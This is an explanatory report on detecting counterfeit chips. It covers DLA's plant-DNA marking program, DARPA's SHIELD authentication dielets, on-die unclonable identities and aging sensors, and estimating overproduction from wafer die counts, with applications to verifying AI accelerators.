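*Novel Approaches for the Detection of Counterfeit Electronic Components*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, argues that counterfeiters have learned the conventional tests and their limits, and use that knowledge to improve their fakes. Sharpe likewise told the Senate that counterfeiters were "most certainly monitoring" what laboratories could detect. Counterfeiters could also learn from test reports under SAE International's AS6171 standard, which list the defects that a test plan doesn't cover, and from SAE's free online tool, which calculates the coverage of a chosen set of tests.

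The dates don't fit the claim very well, at least for the best-known changes. SAE first released AS5553, its standard for equipment makers, in April 2009, and SMT found the acetone-resistant coating that July. Three months is a short time to read a standard, develop a coating and get the chips onto the market. The other two changes came in 2011, and AS6171, which sets out detailed test procedures, didn't appear until 2016.

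Counterfeiters could also learn about inspection methods without reading the published standards. A seller could learn from a rejected shipment that something was wrong, and Vasquez could order laboratory reports on the chips. The trade press also published details of new tests, sometimes years before SAE did. Keeping the standards secret would have held back some information, but it would also have left honest laboratories without common procedures. Deisz, who does not favor broker parts, says that before AS6081 the methods of visual inspection were "all over the map."

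SAE doesn't appear to have answered the accusation directly. The closest thing to a reply is the case Azarian made for the standard as chair of its committee. AS6171 combines many kinds of test, partly to catch well-made counterfeits, and lets laboratories reach the same coverage with different combinations. A counterfeiter who has read the standard still has to get past several tests without knowing exactly which ones the laboratory will run. This is a good argument for combining tests, though it is weaker where several of them look for the same flaw.

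Slow revision looks like a bigger problem than publication. AERI's *AS6171 Counterfeit Detection Methods Standard Finally Released* says the first version of AS6171 took more than seven years to develop. Das reported in April 2026 that a full update was still in progress. The revised section on acoustic microscopy had passed its ballot in December 2020 and was waiting for the committee to release it with the other updates. By contrast, in 2009 Honeywell shared a test for the new coating about two months after SMT found the coating.

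## Marking genuine chips with plant DNA

Laboratories test chips for signs that they are fake, but counterfeiters have learned to remove many of those signs. In 2012 the Defense Logistics Agency told suppliers to mark genuine chips with an ink containing plant DNA, which a counterfeiter would struggle to reproduce, so that inspectors could look for evidence that a chip was genuine. The only company that made the ink was Applied DNA Sciences, a small biotechnology firm in Stony Brook, New York.

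### How the mark works

The ink is a taggant, a material that a company adds to a product so that someone can test its origin later. Applied DNA Sciences makes a DNA sequence that doesn't occur in nature, either by rearranging plant DNA or by synthesizing a new sequence. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, so a stretch of 100 units has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, a 61-digit number. A counterfeiter can't guess the right sequence and has to copy it or get hold of the ink.

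The supplier either prints its usual label with the ink or adds an invisible mark. As Reece explains in *DLA, industry fight counterfeits with DNA technology* (2012), an inspector first checks the chip with a hand-held reader, which detects the ink but can't read the DNA. To identify the sequence, the inspector swabs the mark and sends the swab to a laboratory.

A swab holds very little DNA, so the laboratory copies it with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR). A technician adds primers, short pieces of DNA that match the two ends of the expected sequence. Heat separates the two DNA strands, the primers attach as the mixture cools, and an enzyme copies the stretch between them. Each cycle of heating and cooling roughly doubles the number of copies, so 30 cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion. If the expected sequence isn't on the swab, the primers have nothing to match and very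 little DNA accumulates.

The laboratory therefore has to know in advance which sequences to look for. It also needs a register of who used each one, because the DNA doesn't contain a supplier's name or contract number.

This kind of mark is most useful for catching fakes swapped in after delivery. In the 2015 case described earlier, Jiang Guanghou Yan offered fakes to replace genuine chips that someone would steal from a Navy base. If the Navy's chips had carried a DNA mark, a storekeeper with a reader could have noticed that the replacements lacked it.

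### The trials

A six-month pilot that the agency sponsored with the chipmaker Altera ended in 2011. Workers marked chips at an Altera plant, and the chips went through the normal supply chain to an independent distributor. The marks were still readable after the heat of production. Chris Metz, who ran the agency's office for technical and quality policy, called the pilot a "limited demonstration." In a second phase, SMT Corp. prepared to mark chips that it had inspected and was about to sell.

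In January 2012, Metz told Reece that the ink was easy and inexpensive to apply but needed more testing, and that its success would depend on companies choosing to use it. Seven months later, the agency announced that marking would be mandatory.

The Defense Logistics Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions for DNA Marking* (2014) gives the evidence behind that decision. One project marked about 14,000 parts at a US manufacturer, and another marked more than 350,000 at a large factory overseas. The research lasted over 18 months, and Raytheon and Northrop Grumman took part. An independent laboratory tried to defeat the mark chemically and mechanically and failed. In a trial of the program, the agency confirmed the DNA on every swab it received.

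These results show that a factory can mark chips in large numbers and that a laboratory can read the marks afterwards. They don't give a false positive rate. The agency mentions no unmarked or wrongly marked chips among the swabs, and a laboratory that approved every swab would also have scored 100 percent.

"Chemical and mechanical" attacks also do not seem to include copying the DNA itself. PCR can manufacture DNA as well as detect it, and Applied DNA Sciences' *Announces Exit of DNA Tagging and Security Products and Services Business Segment* (2025) confirms that the company uses it for both. Anyone with a marked chip has a sample of the right DNA, but to copy it they would need either the primers or equipment to work out the sequence. That is probably beyond a workshop that sands and repaints chips, but not beyond a competent biology laboratory.

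Neither project measured whether marking keeps fakes out. To find out, the agency would have had to compare the share of fakes among marked and unmarked purchases, and it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison since. The trials also didn't settle what happens when a licensed supplier mistakenly puts a genuine mark on a recycled chip.

### The mandate of 2012

The Defense Logistics Agency's *DNA AUTHENTICATION MARKING ON ITEMS IN FSC 5962* (2012) announced in August a marking requirement for microcircuits, which make up federal supply class (FSC) 5962. From November 15, 2012, companies selling these chips to the agency had to mark them with DNA from Applied DNA Sciences or one of its licensees. Each supplier needed its own DNA sequence and had to keep records showing that it had used that sequence.

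The rule made no exception for original manufacturers or their authorized distributors, so a company that made a chip in its own factory had to buy another company's ink to prove the chip was real.

The mandate covered only chips that suppliers sold directly to the agency. It didn't cover chips already soldered to a board or bind contractors who built weapons. Most genuine chips of the same types never got a mark, so a missing mark was no reason to suspect a chip outside the agency's own recent stock.

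The mark's meaning also depended on who had applied it. Most suppliers had to show papers tracing the chip back to its manufacturer, but distributors on the agency's list of qualified testing suppliers could sell chips without full papers if they tested them. A manufacturer that marked a chip was therefore vouching for something it had made, while a testing distributor could vouch only that its tests had found nothing wrong. If those tests missed a good clone, the clone went into military stock with an authentic DNA mark, and a later inspector who relied on the mark was more likely to accept the clone than one who ignored it.

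The agency was still looking for alternatives. In October 2012 the Defense Logistics Agency's *RFI for DNA Marking Technologies* (2012) called Applied DNA Sciences the "single known source" of a proven mark and invited other companies to describe what they could offer. The request named four properties of a good mark:

1. It has physical properties that nobody can replicate.
2. Nobody can remove it and attach it to another item.
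3. It identifies the item uniquely, at whatever level the buyer needs.
4. It comes with a system for tracking and authenticating marked items.

The agency also asked how companies would stop manufacturers, distributors and outsiders from diverting or misusing the marking material. A counterfeiter with stolen ink would not need to copy the DNA. Answers were due on November 15, the day the mandate took effect.

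Some manufacturers worried that an extra mark would violate the labeling rules in the military specification for microcircuits. The agency replied that adding a mark didn't count as remarking, although the manufacturer might have to retest whether the printing resists solvents.

Cost was harder to dismiss. Preparing to mark chips cost each distributor more than $50,000, according to AERI's *Distributors No Longer Responsible for DNA Marking of Electronic Components* (2014). The figure is AERI's own, and AERI is a distributor. The agency said it didn't expect the costs to be significant, but it also began reimbursing suppliers for one license a year if they won its contracts. The license covered the unique mark, ink, authentication, monthly reports, detectors and training.

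The fixed cost per chip is high because the agency buys few chips by commercial standards. If 20 suppliers each spent $50,000, the total would be $1 million. Spread over the 85,000 chips that the agency later expected to mark in a year, that is almost $12 a chip, excluding the cost of applying the ink.

### The agency takes over the marking

On December 15, 2014, the agency stopped requiring marks from suppliers in new contracts and gave the job to its own electronics laboratory in Columbus, Ohio. Circuits Assembly reports that the agency also stopped paying for new licenses. Suppliers had to either provide papers tracing each order to the original manufacturer or be on the list of qualified testers.

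In an announcement carried by Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, the agency said that marking by suppliers had deterred counterfeiters but added delay and expense. It gave no figures for the deterrence. Under the new arrangement, a supplier ships its chips to Columbus, where staff mark them and send them to a distribution depot. The agency expected to mark about 85,000 chips a year.

Actual volumes seem to have been somewhat lower. *DNA marking technology improves quality through fraud prevention* (Jones, 2016) reports that the laboratory had marked more than 120,000 chips by September 2016. That works out to roughly 67,000 a year. Jones also puts the number of marked chips in circulation at more than 700,000. If that total includes the roughly 364,000 from the two research projects, those chips make up about half of it.

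Before the move in December 2014, a supplier's sequence on a chip was evidence that the supplier had handled it. Since then, a mark has shown only that the chip passed through the laboratory in Columbus, and any other information about the chip's source has had to come from the agency's records.

### What the authorized suppliers said

Complaints continued after the move to Columbus. *DNA marking of ICs still causing discontent* (McHale, 2015) includes criticism of the program from Lee Mathiesen, operations manager at Lansdale Semiconductor, and Dan Deisz of Rochester Electronics. Both companies compete with brokers, so neither critic was neutral.

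Mathiesen welcomed the end of marking by suppliers and said that ending it had cut prices and delivery times. But staff in Columbus still took genuine chips out of their individual packaging to test and mark them. Each extra handling can damage a chip, and Mathiesen believed that most manufacturers wouldn't honor the warranty afterwards. This objection is strong for chips that came straight from the manufacturer, because the agency already had good evidence of where they came from and the mark added only a way to recognize them later.

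Deisz complained that during the years of the mandate, authorized suppliers refused to use the DNA, leaving brokers as the only bidders. Within six quarters, the agency had gone from buying 80 percent of these chips through authorized sellers to buying 80 percent from brokers, and its costs had doubled.

The figures are Deisz's own, and McHale's article includes no independent check of them, but they are consistent with each other. If both kinds of seller charged the same price before the mandate, the agency kept buying the same quantities, and authorized sellers didn't raise their prices, brokers would have had to charge 2.25 times the old price for total costs to double. That is believable for a seller with no competition. The agency's memo on the 2014 change also gives some support. One stated aim of the change was to get as many suppliers as possible to take part, which suggests that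 many had stayed away.

The mandate limited purchases to agency-approved sources, so these brokers weren't the anonymous online vendors that sold fakes to GAO's investigators. Even so, the shift toward brokers went against the principle behind the defense purchasing rules, which put authorized sellers first. An anti-counterfeiting measure that drives away manufacturers can easily do more harm than good.

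The agency responded that DNA marking was one tool alongside product testing, buying from reputable sources and software that flags odd purchases. It said it had consulted industry "to a reasonable degree," and it expected prices to fall as more companies adopted the technology. Applied DNA Sciences itself told McHale that the ink only helps trace counterfeits and doesn't stop them.

The best argument for the program is that it makes chips traceable. Once a mechanic has taken a chip out of its packet and put it in a bin or on a board, the delivery papers no longer identify it. If the chip then fails, investigators may not know who sold it. The agency said that swabbing one of Columbus's marks would let them identify the supplier, the part and lot numbers, and the contract.

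### One mark or many?

Mathiesen disputed even that, saying the agency put the same DNA on every chip, whether it came from the manufacturer or a broker. If so, the DNA alone couldn't identify a chip's supplier.

The contracts give only partial evidence. ASDNews (2018) reports a two-year contract that included the "creation of unique DNA marks in various inks," but doesn't specify what each mark was unique to, such as a supplier or a period. The Defense Logistics Agency's *CL20203002 DNA Markings* (2021) states that the agency needed at least four marks a year.

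Four sequences is a minimum, and the laboratory may have ordered more. If it used only four, each would cover about 21,000 chips at the expected volume, and the suppliers couldn't each have had their own. The agency's two lists of approved independent distributors had 59 entries between them in 2016, not counting manufacturers. Mathiesen's general point about the DNA was probably close to right.

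The mark can still help with tracing. If the laboratory changes its sequence every few months, a swab shows roughly when the chip went through Columbus. Investigators can combine this with the part number and date code printed on the chip, then search the agency's purchase records. Often only one contract will fit. If two distributors delivered the same amplifier with the same date code in the same period, the search will leave both as possible sources.

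Even narrowing the search to two suspects would have been a good result for the Senate staff who traced the Navy helicopter's transistors by asking one seller after another. However, most of the information in this example comes from the printed label and the agency's database. If the agency had recorded a serial number for every chip and printed it where a mechanic could read it, much of the tracing could have worked without DNA. The DNA would still have helped confirm that the chip was the one in the record, because a counterfeiter can copy a printed number far more easily than DNA.

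### The supplier leaves

When asked in 2014 whether Applied DNA Sciences was a stable company, the Defense Logistics Agency said that the firm had shown this to its satisfaction, and that it had contingency plans in case a main supplier couldn't deliver.

The agency never found a second supplier. In the 2021 notice, it wrote that after extensive research and "numerous requests for information", it had found that only Applied DNA Sciences could do the work. It proposed another contract with the company for three years, with two optional years.

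On February 13, 2025, Applied DNA Sciences announced that it was leaving the DNA tagging business. It had cut about a fifth of its staff, mostly from that business, and said it would keep serving "certain" existing customers, whom it did not name. In August it was still winding the business down, according to its *Applied DNA Reports Third Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results* (2025). The company, now called BNB Plus, still reported $595,341 in product revenue from tagging in a filing for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

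The company changed its name in November 2025. *Applied DNA Rebrands as BNB Plus Corp* describes its new plan, which was to hold BNB, a cryptocurrency associated with the exchange Binance, and earn a return on it. In July 2026, Nasdaq's hearings panel decided to delist the shares because they had traded below a dollar, according to edgar.tools' *BNB Plus receives Nasdaq delisting determination; trading to shift to OTCQB* (2026). In August the shares were at 14 cents, and the company reported a quarterly loss of $4.7 million, according to the Associated Press' *BNB Plus* (2026). The company still makes DNA through a subsidiary, mainly for medicine and diagnostics. By the end of November it had moved most of its cryptocurrency into cash and stablecoins, and on December 2 it replaced its chief executive, who now runs the subsidiary, according to Basis Desk's *BNB Plus Names Shorten CEO, Backs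 GlobalStake* (2026).

The agency approached suppliers again in April 2026, fourteen months after the exit. A contract on the 2021 terms would have reached its five-year limit at about that time, so the request may have been due anyway. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Advanced Microcircuit Traceability and Counterfeit Mitigation Solutions for DLA* (2026) asks for new or alternative ways to trace a chip to its original vendor once it is out of its packaging, and they must work at least as well as plant DNA. According to the procurement site Govly's summary, the method must be durable, leave the chip undamaged, work on a variety of surfaces and mark up to 10,000 devices within seven days. That is about six times the average weekly load at 85,000 chips a year, so the agency presumably wants to mark large deliveries quickly.

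Responses were due on May 22, 2026. The notice did not commit the agency to anything, and no solicitation or award appears to have followed by early December. In April the agency evidently still considered DNA marking its standard, but it hasn't explained how long its supplies will last or who will test the swabs.

Testing the existing marks is the more serious worry. A buyer can replace a discontinued ink with another product, but chips already marked with the old ink will remain in use for years, perhaps decades. To read their marks, a laboratory needs the DNA sequences, the matching primers and the register. If these are lost, an inspector with a hand-held reader can still detect the ink but can't confirm which DNA it contains. The agency could have guarded against this by requiring Applied DNA Sciences to deposit the sequences and testing instructions with a third party. It may have done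 so, but none of its public notices mentions such a condition.

A government that wanted to mark AI accelerators would face the same problem if it relied on one small company's secret formula. It would also have to decide who applies the mark. If customs officers marked every accelerator leaving a port, the marks would be good evidence that those chips had passed through it, but they wouldn't show whether the factory had made extra chips or who held the marked ones a year later. A manufacturer that builds an identity into each chip can vouch for more because it knows which chips it made.

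## Building an authentication chip into the package

In February 2014 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, asked companies to design an identity chip small enough to hide inside another chip's package. It called the program Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD). DARPA's *Tiny, Cheap, Foolproof* (2014) describes the goal as a "dielet" 100 micrometers square, with its own encryption engine and sensors to detect tampering, for less than a penny each. A manufacturer would put the dielet into the package, or someone could later attach one to a chip they already trusted. The dielet would have no electrical connection to the host chip, so the host's designers wouldn't have to change their circuit.

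DARPA wanted a way to authenticate parts without relying on paperwork. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) gives the example of an F-35 component that changes hands 15 times before final installation. If the component contained a dielet, the last owner could test it without asking the earlier owners for their records.

### One authentication, step by step

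Each dielet must first be enrolled. In the design by SRI International, a California research institute, the factory writes a 64-bit serial number and a secret 256-bit key into each dielet's permanent memory while the dielets are still on the wafer, and stores both on a server. When a worker later installs the dielet, the server adds the host chip's identifier to the record.

Suppose a buyer then receives a radar processor with a dielet inside. The check goes roughly like this:

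1. A technician holds a probe over a marked spot on the package. The dielet has no battery and draws its power from the probe's radio waves.
2. The dielet transmits its serial number, and a phone or tablet connected to the probe forwards it to the server.
3. The server picks a fresh random number and sends it, unencrypted, as the challenge.
4. The dielet encrypts this number with its key and returns the result, together with the readings of its tamper sensors.
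5. The server does the same calculation with its own copy of the key. If the results match, the dielet has the right key.
6. The server checks the sensor readings for signs of tampering and looks up which host chip the dielet belongs to.
7. The server adds the check to the dielet's record and sends the technician a pass or a warning.

Engineers call this challenge-response authentication. An eavesdropper who records the response can't reuse it, because the next challenge will be different. A 256-bit key is also too long for anyone to guess. SRI's version takes one to two seconds, including internet delays.

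The server is an obvious target, since an intruder who copied its keys could make dielets that pass every check. It also has to keep running for as long as anyone might want to test the chips, which for military parts can mean decades. Public-key cryptography avoids the first problem by giving each chip a private key and publishing a matching public key, so the checker needs no secrets.

### The Northrop Grumman and SRI designs

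DARPA hired three contractors, Draper Laboratory, Northrop Grumman and SRI International, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SRI International joins Northrop and Draper to safeguard military from counterfeit electronics* (2015). Draper received $4.1 million, but the public results come mainly from the other two. *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small “Dielets”* outlines Northrop Grumman's dielet, and *A microscopic RF Authentication IC for Preventing Counterfeit Electronics*, by Kane, Braun and colleagues, outlines SRI's.

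| | Northrop Grumman | SRI International |
|---|---|---|
| Initial contract | $12.3 million | $6.8 million |
| Manufacturing process | 14 nm | 28 nm, at the foundry TSMC |
| Thickness | 20 micrometers | 30 micrometers |
| Memory for the identity | 320 bits, writable once | 256-bit key and 64-bit serial number |
| Main tamper sensor described | Film that reacts to heat | Resistance of the surrounding epoxy |

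Both dielets are 100 micrometers square, and fitting everything into that area was hard. DARPA's *Teeny Tiny Guardians of Our Chips* (2015) set limits of 100,000 transistors and 50 microwatts. In Northrop's design, the memory alone could take up almost 30 percent of the surface, judging by dimensions published by its supplier, Kilopass (2017).

SRI gave its dielet two antennas, one for power at 5.8 gigahertz and one for data at 3.6 gigahertz. A tag that uses the same channel for both typically needs large capacitors, according to *Authentication Apparatus, System and Methods Using Unclonable Identifiers* (McBride, Kane and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from the project. The dielet can do without these capacitors because separate antennas let it receive power without interruption.

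### Moving a dielet to another chip

A correct response proves that the dielet is genuine, but it authenticates the host chip only if the two can't be separated. Otherwise, a counterfeiter could cut the dielet out of a broken processor, glue it into a fake and pass the check. DARPA therefore wanted dielets that break when someone tries to remove them, with unpowered sensors to record attempts to open the package, unsolder the chip or image its inside.

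Northrop's team concentrated on detecting heat. Sandia National Laboratories was developing a thin film whose electrical resistance would change at temperatures of at least 220°C, according to RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016). If the film has changed on a chip sold as new, the chip has probably been on a board before. A changed film means little on a chip that is supposed to be on a board, because the original soldering may have changed it. A careful recycler might also remove a chip without reaching 220°C, since the tin-lead solder on many older boards melts at about 183°C.

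SRI's patent application describes setting the dielet in epoxy mixed with carbon. Nine small pads on the dielet measure the epoxy's resistance, which depends on where the carbon settled. The server stores these measurements, and anyone who digs the dielet out destroys the carbon pattern that produced them. The resistance also drifts with age, so the server has to accept a range of values and update it over time. If the range is too narrow, old but genuine chips will fail, while a wide range makes it easier to move a dielet to another package undetected.

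*A Packageless Anti Tampering Tag Utilizing Unclonable Sub THz Wave Scattering* (2024), from MIT, describes a tag that applies a similar idea to the outside of an object. The tag sends very high-frequency radio waves into the glue that attaches it to the object and detects how metal particles in the glue scatter them, so the fingerprint comes from the joint between tag and object. The tag measures 4.2 square millimeters, 420 times the area of a dielet.

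Even good sensors can fail to stop a counterfeiter if the protocol reveals whether their readings have changed. In *Secure and Efficient Initialization and Authentication Protocols for SHIELD*, Jin and van Dijk found this flaw in an example protocol from DARPA, which encrypted the challenge and the sensor readings separately and always produced the same output for the same input. A counterfeiter could send a challenge to a genuine chip, move its dielet into a fake, and send the same challenge again. If the two responses were identical, the counterfeiter would know that the sensors had not detected the transfer.

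Suppose the counterfeiter moves 100 dielets and trips the sensors on 90 of them. A counterfeiter who couldn't tell which sensors had tripped would have to sell all 100 chips, and buyers' checks would raise 90 alarms. This trick lets the counterfeiter identify the 90 without the server recording the failures, throw them away, and sell the ten fakes that pass.

Jin and van Dijk's remedy is to mix a counter into the encryption. The counter goes up with every reading, so the same challenge never produces the same response twice. Gaps in the count also show that somebody has read the dielet without the server recording it. If the server records a count of 12 and then 47, there were 34 such readings in between. The new protocol needs one encryption instead of two, and the dielet and server exchange 258 bits instead of 448. Neither Northrop nor SRI appears to have said publicly whether it adopted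 the change.

DARPA overstated the protection when it promised "100 percent assurance" in its launch announcement against recycled, remarked, overproduced and cloned parts and factory rejects. A clone without a dielet would fail authentication, and a false grade or date would not match the server's record. But the dielet in a recycled chip still has the right key, so the buyer has to rely on the sensors. A reject will pass if the factory installed its dielet before the final test and nobody updated the record. Protection against overproduction depends on who controls the supply of dielets.

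### Half a millimeter and one cent

The teams don't appear to have published the distance at which their probes work, but related research for the program measured the power lost across a small gap. *RF and Acoustic methods for Power & Communication*, by Gong, Gao and colleagues, reports a loss of 27 decibels across 500 micrometers, so about one part in 500 of the transmitted power arrived. At that loss, a probe would have to transmit about 25 milliwatts to supply 50 microwatts, before counting losses inside the dielet. Moving the probe 600 micrometers to the side cut the received power to a quarter.

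The team added a set of coils to extend the range and reached 10 centimeters at a loss of 42 decibels. Delivering the same 50 microwatts would then take about 0.8 watts. The team also worked on an ultrasound link, partly because radio waves don't get through metal packages. That could matter for AI accelerators, which often have metal lids and heat sinks.

SRI placed a dielet in a small well in the package of a Xilinx programmable chip, showing that one could go into a real product. Northrop planned to deliver 1,000 working dielets by January 2018 and then test the system with counterfeits deliberately mixed in. Neither the results of that test nor any figure for how many dielets survive packaging appears to be public.

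The evidence on cost is also thin. AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* quotes DARPA's program manager, Serge Leef, as saying the dielet "costs less than one penny," compared with 25 cents or more for existing security devices. But in January 2019 Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* still described one cent as the project's target price, as did a talk by Northrop's Chorosinski. Nobody appears to have made dielets in volume, so Leef's figure is probably a projection.

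A price of one cent per dielet isn't absurd. Northrop expected to cut 3.5 million dielets from a single wafer, so each wafer would bring in $35,000. That would have to cover making the wafer, cutting it up, and testing and programming every dielet.

Installing the dielets would cost extra. SRI proposed that chipmakers ship packaged chips to a special facility, which would fit the dielets and send the chips back or on to a customer. For a cheap chip, this additional step could easily cost more than the dielet. It would also require extra handling of genuine chips, which was one of the manufacturers' complaints about DNA marking.

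### Why the dielet didn't spread

Around 2019 DARPA rated SHIELD at technology readiness level 6, meaning a prototype had worked in a realistic setting. Leef told AFCEA that a large defense contractor and a major new weapons program were possible users, and that some chip companies might license the technology. DARPA's program page now lists SHIELD as complete and names no adopter. No manufacturer or defense contract appears to have used the dielet since. In April 2026 the Defense Logistics Agency was still asking industry for new ways to trace a chip outside its packaging, which a dielet could have done if one had been on the market.

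Part of the work passed to a newer program, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS). DARPA (2020) announced two teams, one led by the design-software company Synopsys and one consisting of Northrop, IBM and two universities. Northrop and IBM were to start from SHIELD's technology and build a system that manages a chip's keys, certificates and tracking data throughout its life, so it seems that mostly the record-keeping survived.

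They planned to keep the records on a distributed ledger, a database that several parties hold copies of. This makes it hard to alter an old entry unnoticed, but a dishonest company could still make a false entry.

The rest of AISS deals with the main die. DARPA blamed the slow adoption of security features on chip developers' limited expertise, high costs and a lack of suitable design tools. It therefore wanted software that automatically adds a "security engine" to a design and lets the designer weigh protection against speed, power and area. It aimed to cut the time to produce a hardened design from a year to a week.

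Even with better tools, paying for the dielets would still be a problem. Suppose a company sells 10 million $5 chips a year, and a dielet costs 11 cents with installation. The company would spend $1.1 million a year on dielets. If the military buys 10,000 of the chips, that comes to $110 for each one it buys, or 22 times the chip's price. Most of the other customers buy directly from the company or its distributors and have little reason to pay more for proof that their chips are real.

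The company could put dielets only into the chips it sells to the military, but then a chip on the open market without one would be no more suspicious than before. The benefit would also come late, because the military needs the most help with chips that went out of production years ago, and those have no dielets.

Chipmakers do have something to gain from dielets. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that US manufacturers lose $7.5 billion a year to counterfeiting. But a dielet can prevent those losses only where buyers check the dielet, and some buyers know they are getting fakes.

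Cost is much less of an obstacle for AI accelerators, because a few cents or even a few dollars hardly matter on a $30,000 product. The manufacturer can also afford to put the security circuitry on the main die.

### An identity in the main die

SHIELD's managers were already moving toward this approach. The 2018 presentation by Bernstein and colleagues suggests building the dielet's circuit into unused space on the host chip. A patent titled *On-chip RF interrogation for heterogeneous RFIDS* describes an intermediate design, in which the dielet is fixed permanently to the host die and the host contains the reader. This removes the need for an outside probe, but the host's designers now have to add a circuit, so they may as well put the key in the host too.

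The simplest way to give the chip an identity is to write a key into the die's permanent memory. Designers can also use a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit that derives an identity from small manufacturing differences that even the factory can't reproduce. One common kind uses SRAM, the fast memory found on most processors. In each memory cell, one of two opposing halves is usually slightly stronger, so the cell tends to start with the same value every time the power comes on. The pattern of ones and zeros across many cells serves as a fingerprint.

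Some cells are almost evenly balanced and change value from one start to the next, so the checker has to tolerate a few errors. In an invented example with 128 cells, readings from two different chips differ in about half, or 64. A later reading of the same chip differs from its first in about 8 cells (6 percent) when the chip is new, and in about 26 (20 percent) after years of hard use.

| Differences the checker allows | Chance that a different chip passes | Chance that the right chip fails when new | Chance that it fails after years of use |
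|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 1.5 billion | Under 1 in a billion | 14% |
| 40 | 1 in 75,000 | Under 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,100 |

The figures are based on the assumption that the cells vary independently. A looser limit keeps old chips from failing the check but lets more of the wrong chips pass. Using more cells reduces both kinds of error, and a large processor has plenty of them.

A secret key for challenge-response authentication can't contain any errors, because one wrong bit produces a completely different response. The manufacturer therefore stores correction data when it enrolls the chip, and the chip uses this data to rebuild the same key each time it starts. Because the key itself isn't stored, a thief who takes apart a switched-off chip won't find it in memory.

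The behavior of a chip's memory may also help identify chips that weren't designed to be identified this way. Talukder, Ferdaus and Rahman (2021), in *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips*, propose a way to test chips without opening the package. They argue that checking memory should also catch most counterfeit processors and programmable chips, since most modern ones contain memory.

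An AI accelerator often has several dies in one package, and a key on one die doesn't authenticate the rest. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) describes a method by Deric and Holcomb that derives a fingerprint from signal delays on the links between dies. Replacing one die should change some of the delays. The survey also describes a method by Mosavirik and colleagues that measures the impedance of the power wiring, which changes if someone probes, polishes or even scratches a die. It describes both methods as more practical than photographing the inside of each part with an electron microscope, which can take several hours and often requires opening the package.

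*Wear* has to be detected separately, because a used chip keeps its key and fingerprint. An on-chip aging sensor can do this. A typical design has two ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates whose signal flips at a regular rate. One runs whenever the chip has power, and the other runs only during a test. Both start at nearly the same speed, but transistors slow down with use, so the difference in speed grows.

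For example, if factory variation alone can make the two differ by 0.5 percent, a gap of 2 percent is clear evidence of earlier use, while a few days of use would probably go unnoticed. A counter that records total operating hours in write-once memory measures use more directly. *Quantifiable Assurance* (2022), a survey of chip security, cites research on using on-chip sensors against recycled parts. These sensors work only if the designers included them. For older chips, inspectors need outside measurements such as Richman's side-channel test.

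*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025), which cites AISS, proposes grouping different kinds of security circuits in a protected area of the chip. Leading AI accelerators already contain their own keys, with certificates from the manufacturer.

The dielet's biggest weakness is that a counterfeiter can move it to another chip. Putting the key on the main die removes this weakness, because a counterfeiter can't move the key without moving the die that does the computing. A correct response therefore identifies that die, as long as nobody has extracted the key. Like any other authenticity test, it doesn't identify the owner, and the manufacturer's server can list only the last reported owner.

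## Counting chips at the factory: overproduction and cloned dies

A key in the main die identifies a chip that the manufacturer has registered, but it doesn't show how many unregistered chips the factory made. Overproduced and cloned parts are the counterfeits most like an unregistered AI accelerator, because they can be new, working chips that don't appear in the design company's records.

An overproduced die is physically identical to the registered ones, so inspection can't identify it. An inspector needs either a count showing that the factory made more dies than it reported, or a key that the design company issues only to chips it has registered.

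A good clone may run the same software as the original, but it should fail a challenge-response test if each chip has its own secret key. The manufacturer normally adds this key after making the die, or derives it from tiny manufacturing differences, so a counterfeiter who copies the design doesn't get the key. This protection is much weaker if the designer puts the same key in every chip, because a counterfeiter then has to extract it only once.

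### How rare these parts are

Recycled and remarked parts account for more than four-fifths of the counterfeit incidents in the 2014 survey by Guin, Huang and colleagues, and the other five types make up the rest.

In a well-known case, counterfeiters cloned the FT232, a cheap chip from the Scottish company FTDI that connects equipment to a computer's USB port. Engineers who opened the fakes found a different circuit that behaved like the original. In October 2014, FTDI released a Windows driver that detected the fakes and changed their identification number, so computers stopped recognizing them. FTDI withdrew the driver after an outcry from people who had unknowingly bought fakes.

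Complex clones take much more work. Azarian says a clone built for sabotage needs substantial resources to be effective, such as those of a nation-state engaged in cyberwarfare.

Documented cases of overproduced chips are even harder to find. The nearest recent example is the surplus of Omnetics connectors on the Chinese market, and those could have been clones. But overproduction isn't necessarily rare. An overproduced chip usually works, so its owner has no reason to send it to a laboratory.

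Nobody is likely to clone a leading AI accelerator and sell it as genuine. Copying the design would save a thief the cost of developing it, which *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts at more than $500 million. But the thief would still need a factory that could build the chip, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips as of 2023. TSMC also makes Nvidia's accelerators, so ordering a copy of one there would be risky.

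A government with its own chip industry is a more plausible cloner. It would have to adapt the stolen layout to its own manufacturing process, but copies that failed Nvidia's authenticity test would still be useful to it if they could train AI models. Under an international agreement on computing power, those clones would be unregistered accelerators even if nobody misrepresented them to a buyer.

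### How many dies a wafer holds

To count dies, an inspector starts with the wafer. A common formula estimates how many whole dies of area S fit on a round wafer of diameter d:

dies per wafer = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Nvidia's H100 die measures 814 square millimeters and a standard wafer is 300 millimeters across, so the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies per wafer.

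At about 63 die positions per wafer, a run of 1,000 wafers has about 63,000. The foundry and the designer know the exact number because they agree on the wafer's layout before production. Outsiders are much less certain about the yield, the share of dies that work. If the factory reports a yield of 60 percent when the real figure is 65 percent, it declares 37,800 good dies but has 40,950, which leaves 3,150 unreported. At $30,000 per finished accelerator, those dies could become about $95 million worth of hardware.

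An outsider could try to estimate the yield from the factory's general rate of defects. In the simplest model, defects land at random and a single one ruins a die:

yield = e^(−S × D)

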